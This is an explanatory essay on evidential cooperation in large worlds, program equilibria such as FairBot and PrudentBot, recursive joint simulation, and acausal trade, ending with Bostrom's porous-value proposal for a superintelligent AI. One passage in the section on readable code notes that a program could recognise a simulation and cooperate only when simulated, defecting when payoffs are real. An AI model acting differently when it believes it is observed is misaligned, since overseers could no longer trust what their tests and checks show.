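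Ordinary reciprocity could also support giving in a circle, but only if the game were repeated. The effects of Alice's gift would then have to get back to her through Bella and Clara, and a single player who failed to respond would break the chain, which becomes more likely as the circle grows. The evidential reason concerns only Alice and the player before her, so it is as strong in a circle of a thousand as in a circle of three.

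Agents in different places will also have different options, a difficulty that Nguyen and colleagues address using a three-agent circle. One of their agents chooses between clapping her hands and doing nothing, and nothing marks clapping as the cooperative act. They propose that she describe her choice as giving money or keeping it. If the others redescribe their choices in the same way, all three face the same decision. More generally, an agent can ask whether to commit to cooperating with other agents who practise ECL, whatever that turns out to involve.

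The proposal works only if the agents settle on the same description. That seems likely in the case Nguyen and colleagues suggest, where the agents are copies of one language model with almost identical prompts. It is much less certain for civilisations with separate histories, which may divide up their options differently.

Help can also flow in only one direction. In Oesterheld's *donation ladder*, players stand in a long line, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next. Nobody knows her own position. A player who gives has evidence that the player before her gave, and she almost certainly has someone before her. Oesterheld applies this to a powerful civilisation that discovers a weak one and could seize its resources without fear of revenge. If civilisations' decisions correlate, sparing the weaker one is evidence that any stronger civilisation would spare the powerful one. A civilisation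 that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason to spare others, unless it were updateless.

According to CLR, an agent should therefore help whichever cooperators' values it can help most, even if the holders of those values can do nothing in return. Oesterheld lets the agent exclude only those who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because every cooperator knows that this exclusion will never apply to her.

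Narrower exclusions tend to backfire, just as hoping to be the only defector does. In Oesterheld's example, the reasoning that leads a player named Dennis to "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" would lead another player, Dana, to make an exception for Dana. Pretending to help doesn't work either. A convincing pretence can bring the same rewards as real help in ordinary dealings, but here nobody is watching, and a half-hearted effort is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are making half-hearted efforts too.

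### A model with a million agents

So far, each agent has had different values. In a large universe, many agents will share a given agent's values, and her choice is also evidence about what they will choose. This counts against cooperating, because if she gives up resources that would have served her values, others who share those values are likely to do the same.

Nguyen and colleagues include both effects in a model with a million agents. Consider one agent who shares her values with 9,999 others, while the remaining 990,000 have different values. Every agent can either take $1 for its own values or produce $3 and spread it evenly over the values of all million agents. Since 10,000 agents are 1% of the population, each $3 that anyone spreads brings $0.03 to her values. Her choice changes the chance that another agent chooses likewise by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001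 if it doesn't. Her values can then expect the following gains from her choice:

| Source of the gain | She takes $1 | She spreads $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The 9,999 others who share her values | 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 = $20.00 | 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 = $0.60 |
| The 990,000 with other values | $0 | 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 = $29.70 |
| **Total** | **about $21** | **about $30** |

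She should therefore cooperate, and nearly all of the gain comes from agents whose values differ from hers.

The result depends on the two influences, 0.002 and 0.001. Call her influence on agents who share her values s and her influence on the rest o. When an agent who shares her values spreads $3 instead of taking $1, her values lose $0.97. When an agent with other values does so, they gain $0.03. Cooperating is better if

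990,000 × 0.03 × o > 0.97 × (1 + 9,999 × s)

where the 1 stands for her own act. If s is 0.002, o has to be above about 0.0007, or 34% of s. As 9,999 × s becomes larger, her own act matters less, and the break-even point falls slightly to 33%. She should cooperate, then, if her influence on agents with other values is at least about a third of her influence on her own kind.

The threshold is a third because cooperating turns $1 into $3. If it turned $1 into $10, an influence about 9% as large would be enough. In the extreme case, nobody else shares an agent's values. She is then the only member of her kind, and her influence on her own act is 1, so she needs an o above about a third. The condition dkb > u gives the same answer, since she spreads $3 over everyone at a cost of $1.

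Suppose both influences are a hundred times weaker, at 0.00002 and 0.00001. Taking the dollar is then worth about $1.20 and spreading the money only about $0.33, because her own dollar outweighs what her choice indicates about others. If the population is a thousand times larger, with the same proportions, taking the dollar is worth about $201 and spreading the money about $303. Her own dollar hardly matters in a large enough population, however weak the influences are, but cooperation isn't worthwhile in a population of any size if the ratio between the influences is too low.

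Nguyen and colleagues call the size of this ratio highly contested, and DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. The model also assumes that each set of values has the same number of supporters and that no set conflicts with another, which makes every agent's situation alike. An agent with rare values, or values that many others oppose, could get a worse bargain.

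### What the agents must care about and be able to do

To gain from this cooperation, an agent has to care about states of the world, including parts it will never see. Someone who cares only about her own experiences, or only about following certain rules herself, gains nothing when a distant stranger promotes her values. Oesterheld thinks most people care about consequences to some extent, but their concern seems to weaken with distance. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, yet they give relatively little to charity and usually prefer local causes.

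Caring about distant places may not be enough for cooperation. Oesterheld invents a species called the Namuhs, who think a lot about decision theory but care only about Namuhs, whose bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We can't help them, however closely their reasoning resembles ours. An agent that doesn't know about our part of the universe can't set out to help us, but we can still help it if its values extend this far.

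The agents must also have some idea of what the others value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the proposers of FDT, has argued that human values are fragile because leaving out a single element could ruin the result. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Anyone trying to serve alien values by deducing them from first principles could easily make a similar mistake.

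Oesterheld considers human values less fragile than this, and adds that a helper in ECL doesn't have to satisfy any particular species. If the values of evolved beings vary fairly continuously, a helper who misjudges one species will probably benefit another. If they form small, isolated clusters, a helper whose guess is slightly wrong may benefit nobody. CLR suggests starting with the values we observe on Earth, on the assumption that substantial parts of the universe resemble it. Nguyen and colleagues think some broad guesses are fairly safe, for example that agents who practise ECL tend to want more resources.

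Oesterheld rejects the possible objection that an agent should promote its own values in its own region because they are the only ones it knows about. The agent doesn't know how common its own values are elsewhere either. People on Earth hold a wide variety of values, and nobody has a special reason to think that hers are the most widespread. This argument would be weaker on a planet where everyone agreed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formally treats this cooperation as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. The agents also have to decide how much weight to give each set of values.

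An agent may know what others want but be unable to provide it. Oesterheld imagines civilisations of mathematicians who value only new and interesting results and are better at finding them than anyone else. People on Earth might know exactly what these mathematicians want, but the mathematicians would probably have already proved anything we could prove.

Finally, cooperation has to produce gains. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants only paperclips and a king in another universe wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. Every ton one of them uses for the other is a ton they can't use for themselves, so an exchange would leave both where they started. If production becomes more efficient as the quantity grows, splitting the steel would make both worse off, and each should make only one product.

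Most values are probably easier to combine. Nguyen and colleagues give three sources of gain that also explain why people trade. First, an agent may get less and less from more resources in its own region while still gaining from the first improvements elsewhere, like the woman who has almost eliminated suffering where she lives. Second, agents may be better placed to promote some values than others. Third, a single act may serve several values, since a society can be both happy and virtuous.

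### The difficulty that infinite worlds raise

An infinite universe is one of the simplest reasons to expect very many agents, but it makes their total gains from different choices hard to compare. Suppose infinitely many correlated agents each gain $1 if they defect and $2 if they cooperate. By the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, the two totals are equal, so an agent who cares about the total has no reason to prefer either choice. Philosophers call this *infinitarian paralysis*. Modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours, leads to a related problem. If everything possible happens in some world regardless of what anyone chooses, no act seems better than another.

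CLR replies that this problem isn't specific to ECL. In an infinite universe, curing one person's illness also leaves the total unchanged, so anyone who judges acts by total value needs a solution. That is true, but a solution for ordinary acts might not work for ECL. For example, one proposal ranks acts only by the differences they cause. Curing an illness makes a finite difference, so it ranks above doing nothing. But the benefits of ECL come mostly from acts that the agent doesn't cause, so this proposal would leave those benefits out. Oesterheld observes that a choice correlated with those of infinitely many agents can affect an infinite amount of value, even though each agent's physical effects are finite. He isn't sure whether this makes the problem harder or brings it closer to a solution, but he expects a solution to preserve most of the conclusions reached for finite worlds.

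Another proposal is to compare the totals within a region and let the region grow without limit. If cooperators gain $2 each and defectors $1, and agents are spread fairly evenly through space, cooperation produces the larger total in every sufficiently large region. This suits the model of Nguyen and colleagues, because in a large population their break-even point depends on the proportion of agents who share one's values rather than the number. In an infinite population, however, even the proportion depends on the order of counting. If infinitely many agents share one's values and infinitely many don't, one can list them so that the first group makes up 1% of the list or 99%. Counting outwards by distance is a natural order within a single space, but separate universes and Everett branches have no distance between them.

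## Cooperating by simulating another agent or proving what it will do

In the simulation approach, an agent can inspect the decision procedure of one particular other agent, whereas in ECL no agent examines any other. Game theorists study a formal version of this in which two players each submit a computer program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could gain by changing only their own program.

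These programs receive complete information about each other, unlike the policies in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, which received only a single noisy number. In both cases, a causal decision theorist can accept the results.

### Cooperating only with an identical program

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee proposed it in 1984, Howard in 1988, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who coined the term "program equilibrium", in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In the standard game, two CliqueBots cooperate and their principals get 2 each. If one principal submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that principal gets at most 1.

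Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a general result about which payoffs an equilibrium can produce. Programs can sustain any payoffs that some combination of strategies would produce, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on her. The principals agree on a strategy for each player, and each submits a program that plays its part if the others submitted the agreed programs and punishes them otherwise.

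In the standard game, either player can limit the other to a payoff of at most 1 by defecting. There is therefore an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first principal gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 2.4, but the first would lose by deviating, because she would then get at most 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the principals still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

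CliqueBot is brittle because it compares the programs' text and ignores their behaviour. If one principal types an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", the two programs defect against each other even though both principals had the same plan. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but the principals would have to work out beforehand which programs belonged on it.

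Looking for telltale features in an opponent's code is no safer. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld describes an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He recalls that the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### The regress

A better program would respond to the other program's behavior. It could run the other program, passing in its own code as input, and copy the result. This works well against programs that always cooperate or always defect. It would also work if one principal submitted this program first and the other then chose a reply, since the second principal would see that it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

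If both principals submit the copying program, however, each program simulates the other simulating it, so the simulations never end and neither program acts. The rule to copy each other also doesn't determine what they should do, because they would satisfy it equally well by both cooperating or both defecting.

### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress by adding one line to the copying program. His *ε-grounded* program works as follows:

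1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program's code as its input, and do whatever it does.

Suppose both principals submit this program and ε is 5%. The first program will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on, but each program in this chain has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and ending it. On average the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 19. The chance that it reaches 100 simulations is about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate.

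To see when a principal should want her own program to cooperate with this one, let q be the probability that hers does so. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the standard game, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. Her expected payoff is

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

This increases with q as long as ε is below 1/2. If ε is 5%, a program that always defects gets 1.1 and one that always cooperates gets 2. The principal is indifferent if ε is 1/2 and should defect if it is higher.

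The limit on ε is equivalent to the earlier threshold for d. When her program switches from defecting to cooperating, the other's probability of cooperating rises by 1 − ε, which must be more than 1/2. ε can be larger when the other's cooperation is worth more. In the game used in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the other's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own still costs 1, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

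Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating without simulating corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later one. He shows how to convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. For example, a player who always defects gains a little against tit for tat in the first round, and also gains a little against the ε-grounded program. The conversion covers only strategies that respond to the other player's last move alone. It excludes "win-stay, lose-shift", which also depends on the player's own last move.

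A smaller ε leaves less room for exploitation but makes the program slower. If ε is 0.1%, two such programs run 999 simulations on average, each returning the same cooperative move to the program that called it. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise this pattern and skip most of the simulations.

### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it simulates both whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, each simulation will usually start two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when ε, the probability of cooperating outright, is below 1/2, the chance that this process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 5%, the process runs forever at least 94% of the time.

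A program can avoid this by simulating one of the others, chosen at random. That is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a program that detects a defection can punish everyone by defecting. It fails when the program has to punish the right player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, two players can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8 for themselves, and the third can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If the third player's program simulates one of the two and finds that she defects, it can't determine whether she defected first or was retaliating.

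Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by assigning each program a round in an imaginary repeated game. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and each finds its round by counting the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, at every earlier round, by giving them the same sequence with some of the opening numbers removed. Every simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process must end. Each program also has access to the whole history of play, including who defected first. The simulations still multiply, but most are duplicates, and programs that store earlier results finish in a reasonable time on average.

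With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. This matches Tennenholtz's theorem except in borderline cases, and the players don't need to write identical code.

Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't always sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do so, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects for three-quarters of the random sequences it might receive. Each of the other programs detects this in its own simulations at most three-quarters of the time. Since they draw their random numbers separately, both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The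 first pirate then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, these pirates cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness if their programs use one another's code only by running it. The difficulty disappears in games, such as the standard one, where each player's act adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs whatever the others do. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's program to players who need one another's private information to cooperate.

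### Cooperating on finding a proof

Another way out of the regress is to prove what a program will do without running it. The easiest example to follow is a program that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described in 2022. It looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against an exact copy, it has to prove only that if this program cooperates, then this program cooperates, which is trivial. If the copy's code has an extra space, the proof is slightly longer.

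Barasz and colleagues' *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that when two FairBots meet, both find proofs and cooperate. This isn't obvious, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's, so it seems just as consistent for both searches to fail.

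His proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in PA". **Löb's theorem** then reads:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. If PA proved □P → P for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove □P → P for every P, even though whatever is provable ought to be true.

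Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it is provable that the other does, so PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together, these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

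Each FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates. The two needn't be written in the same programming language, or even search for proofs in the same formal system. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only truths.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. The same argument, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, shows that two programs that look for proofs of each other's defection will both defect. Filan likens writing such a program to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it is important to choose one with a good outcome.

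### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to avoid this. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it and a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second test, and cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, which pass both.

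The second proof needs a slightly stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this consistency as an axiom for the second search.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a reworded copy of itself |
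|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| ε-grounded program | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program considered only what it could prove about its opponent's behaviour towards itself. If it provably cooperated with FairBot, FairBot would provably cooperate in return. The program then could not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it would have to treat them the same way.

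Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately facetious example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so one can describe it as a player that always cooperates. Nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

Oesterheld is less sure about exploiting a CooperateBot that a strategic opponent wrote. That opponent might have chosen at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploited the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Whether exploitation is worthwhile thus depends on why the opponent is a CooperateBot, which may not be clear from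 its code.

No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program. *TrollBot*, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but have no formal criterion for excluding them.

When two principals write their programs separately, it matters more whether different sensible designs cooperate with one another. Oesterheld proves that FairBot, the ε-grounded program, a modified PrudentBot, and the program of Critch, Dennis and Russell all do. Each of them defects against CliqueBot, however, and CliqueBot defects against them.

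Löb's theorem can be used to prove that FairBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program cooperates whenever its opponent does, either outright or by copying. Therefore, if it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and so the ε-grounded program does too. By Löb's theorem, this implies that the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs to be modified because the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. The modified PrudentBot must accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some high probability, set no higher than 1 − ε.

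### Bounded proofs and Payor's lemma

Nobody could run FairBot as described, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. A runnable version would check all proofs up to some maximum length and defect if none shows that the other agent cooperates. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this case, but Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources. Two bounded FairBots cooperate if both search far enough, even if their limits differ.

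Proofs may also take less computation than simulations. According to *Acausal normalcy*, two agents can each write out an argument about the other far more efficiently than running nested simulations, and without infinite recursion. But this works only if the other program is simple enough to reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas the ε-grounded program only has to run the network.

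James Payor found a simpler theorem that can replace Löb's for this purpose. **Payor's lemma** reads:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it in terms of trust. Let x be the statement that a group of agents cooperates. Call the group *trustworthy* if, whenever it is provable that the group cooperates, it does cooperate, which is the statement □x → x. Suppose that the members all cooperate if it is provable that the group is trustworthy. The proof that they cooperate then goes as follows:

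1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, since it then cooperates whether or not anyone can prove it: x → (□x → x).
2. Therefore, if it provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy: □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, a provably trustworthy group cooperates. Combined with step 2, this gives □x → x, so the group is trustworthy.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof that the group is trustworthy, so it is provably trustworthy: □(□x → x).
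5. By the assumption again, the group cooperates: x.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch uses Payor's lemma to prove cooperation in groups of any size. The proof of Löb's theorem is harder than that of Payor's lemma and involves constructing an extra sentence that refers to its own provability. Critch estimates that using the lemma is about three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, judged by the length and complexity of the proofs.

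Some researchers also hope to extend the lemma to agents who are only fairly confident about what the others will do. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities, so it can't be used here. LessWrong's entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

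### Watching a simulation of one's own game

In program games, the principals are the players, and their programs only follow instructions. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead treats the simulated agents as players who choose for themselves. In its scenario, two AI agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, they watch a device run copies of them through the same game.

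If each agent simulates the other only once, they still won't cooperate. The real agents know they are real because they have seen a simulation and their copies haven't. Neither real agent can now affect what the other will do, so both defect. The copies can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore make the simulation *recursive*. The copies also watch a simulation before they choose, the copies in that simulation watch another, and so on. Each simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of failing to start, in which case the agents who would have watched it must choose without it. The agents one level up see those choices and then make their own, and this continues until the real agents have seen the results from every level. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs, and every agent, real or simulated, cares only about those payoffs.

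An agent that has watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or is itself in a simulation that others are watching, and the chance that it is real is 1%. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. In the standard game, an agent that defects gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the real agents will see its defection and defect themselves, which leaves it with 1. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 from cooperating. If p is the chance that the device runs each further simulation, the expected payoff from defecting is 3 − 2p. The agents can therefore sustain cooperation when p is at least 1/2, which means the chance of refusal can be at most 1/2, the same limit as for ε.

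This arrangement is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to the first round, while the real game corresponds to the last. There seems to be one difference, because every round of a repeated game counts and here only the last one does. Kovarik and colleagues show that this leaves expected payoffs unchanged:

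- In the repeated game, round k takes place with probability p^(k−1). Multiplying all payoffs by 1 − p, to put them on the same scale as a single game, gives round k a weight of p^(k−1)(1 − p).
- If only the last round counts, the weight of round k is the probability that it is the last, which is also p^(k−1)(1 − p).

Any set of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games carries over, for any number of players. Unwelcome equilibria carry over too, such as both agents always defecting, or one forcing the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because each side has to agree to use it and can refuse if it expects to lose, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

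A fixed limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that had seen the maximum number would know it was real and would defect. An agent that had seen one fewer could foresee this, so it would also defect, and so on down to the first. To cooperate, the agents need to be uncertain about when play will end, as in a repeated game.

### Readable code, computing power and a program that stays fixed

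All these results assume that each side can reliably read or run the other's decision procedure. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and see only the slightest analogy with people's ability to read each other. Governments and companies may be somewhat closer to exchanging source code, since outsiders can read their laws and published rules.

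Even where programs already deal with one another, their owners may not want to disclose the code. Filan and Oesterheld discuss stock trading, much of which is automated, but where a firm that revealed its program would help its competitors. Kovarik and colleagues note that agents should be able to cooperate without revealing everything, just as a person can show that she doesn't plan to betray someone without handing over her bank password. Agents without access to each other's code must predict each other in some other way.

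The programs also need enough computing power. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the bounded versions of their programs might take too long to run in practice. Greater power on one side may not be enough, because a program can also fail to cooperate with a cooperative opponent that is too complicated for it. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots, each of which looks for its proof under stronger assumptions than the last. If a program of the kind they study defects against DefectBot, it reaches mutual cooperation with none of the FairBots beyond some point in the series.

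Finally, the program that acts has to be the one the other side examined. A principal who could replace her program after the other had read it would switch to DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2. If the other principal foresaw this, she would have no reason to submit a cooperative program. Publishing code is therefore useful only if something prevents its owner from changing or overriding it.

A program that could recognise a simulation would cause the same problem even if its code never changed, because it could cooperate when simulated and defect when the payoffs were real. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which this is easy to prevent. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does, and both authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each sends her a program that receives a list of the amounts given in earlier simulations and returns an amount to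 give. The programs receive no other information, so neither can detect whether its answer will move any money. If the programs had to make the payments through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems for her simulations.

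## Trade between agents who can only predict each other

In program games, each player's program reads or runs the other's code. Two civilisations that will never meet cannot exchange code, so each has to work out from general knowledge whether the other exists and what it is like. They engage in *acausal trade* if each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

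The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* recommends as further reading a March 2012 wiki article by Joshua Fox and others on the discussion site LessWrong. The article presents acausal trade as a step beyond the work of Hofstadter and Drescher, whose cooperators resemble each other. Trading partners can have different goals and think differently, as long as each can predict the other.

In a toy example from LessWrong, one goal requires mainly time and the other mainly space. An agent with the first goal might find itself in a universe with plenty of space and little time, where it could do little for its own goal but a great deal for the other. An agent with the second goal might find itself in the opposite situation. If someone chose each agent's program before knowing where it would run, the best program for either goal would serve the other goal in a universe better suited to it, provided the other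 program did the same in return.

### The steps of an exchange

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch illustrates the usual story with one civilisation, A, that values animal welfare and another, B, that values beautiful paperclips. Suppose that, as in the standard game, each can give up 1 unit of value to give the other 2.

A can't observe B, so it has to infer that something like B probably exists from physics, estimates of how often intelligent life arises, and what it knows about the goals that minds tend to have. LessWrong suggests that a superintelligence would expect others to exist, because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal. B has to make the same inference about A. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades*, describes how this can fail on one side. An agent may correctly identify the partners that would suit it best, but realise that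 they consider agents like itself too rare to be worth helping.

A also has to work out what B wants. Simple goals are easier to deduce, and the best partners have goals that hardly compete. In Armstrong's example, an agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green things can both make green staples. Other goals are nearly impossible to serve from far away. If B wants every node in its network to know the name of every other node, a second, unconnected network is useless to it. If B wants a high average quality of some object, extra copies may even do harm. When A guesses wrong, A loses 1 and B gains nothing, so B has no reason to help in return if it foresees the mistake.

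A then has to predict how B decides. If B would help regardless of what A does, or would never help, A does better by keeping its resources. A has a reason to help only if B's help depends on B's prediction of A. B likewise needs to know whether A's help depends on A's prediction of B.

Finally, each acts in its own region, and neither learns whether the other kept its side of the bargain. According to LessWrong, a good enough predictor would also foresee A planning to help and then backing out at the last moment, so A would lose B's help.

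This reply requires more than a high chance that B will help, as an example in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* shows. A student of history discovers that a vanished civilisation wanted apples left in particular places and would pay for them with gifts to charity. She thinks its descendants survive and would send $50 to a charity she likes if she left an apple in the right spot. The essay argues that people often trade without first meeting the other side or without checking afterwards, and that uncertainty about the return only lowers how much it is worth giving. A commenter answers that the descendants presumably check for the apple, so the apple causes the donation. If they only *expected* her to leave one, they would donate whether or not she did. The commenter is right that uncertainty isn't the only problem, because a 90% chance of a donation gives her no reason to leave an apple if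 the chance would also be 90% without it.

### When the predictions are unreliable

Suppose you play the standard game against a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if it predicts that you will and defects otherwise. Its prediction is correct with probability q, whichever act you choose. The two acts then match with probability q, so d is 2q − 1 and, as before, cooperating is better when q is above 3/4. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. At 70%, it is 1.4 for cooperating and 1.6 for defecting.

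So far we have assumed you know that your partner is a conditional cooperator. But a distant partner might not exist or might never help anyone, and in either case you get nothing back. If r is the probability that the partner exists and cooperates conditionally, then the dependence d is r(2q − 1), which still has to exceed 1/2.

| Accuracy of the partner's prediction (q) | How probable a conditional cooperator must be (r) |
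|---|---|
| 100% | above 50% |
| 95% | above 56% |
| 90% | above 63% |
| 80% | above 83% |
| 75% or less | no probability is high enough |

These figures are high because an agent who helps loses half as much as the other side gains, and they would be lower if the helper lost less.

Prediction errors do more damage when both agents cooperate conditionally. Suppose each agent does whatever it predicts the other will do, and its predictions are 95% accurate whether the other cooperates or defects. If each cooperates with probability p, then p = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = 1/2 and each agent cooperates only half the time, even though both are excellent predictors. They cooperate more often if their errors favour predicting cooperation. If each mistakes a cooperator for a defector 1% of the time and a defector for a cooperator 10% of the time, p rises to about 91%. The ε-grounded program achieves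 cooperation through a similar bias, since it sometimes cooperates without simulating the other agent but never defects without doing so.

When agents can choose how much to help, doubt about whether the other exists also reduces how much they trade. Suppose an agent that raises the other's utility by x lowers its own by x²/2, and each thinks the other exists with probability q. If both give x, each expects to gain qx − x²/2. This is highest when x = q, where it equals q²/2. Halving q therefore cuts the expected gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", since each agent is less likely to receive help and also gives less.

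### Bostrom's porous values

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a use of acausal trade for people who are about to build a superintelligent AI and don't know how to give it good values. As a fallback, they could add a simple goal that the AI can't achieve alone but that distant AIs could help with using very few resources. For example, the AI might want every region the size of the observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. Distant AIs would make the file in return for some influence over what this AI does. If some of them cared about the civilisations that build AIs, they could use that influence to have this AI look after the people around it. Bostrom calls such a value *porous* because it extends through a large volume and leaves most of it free for other things.

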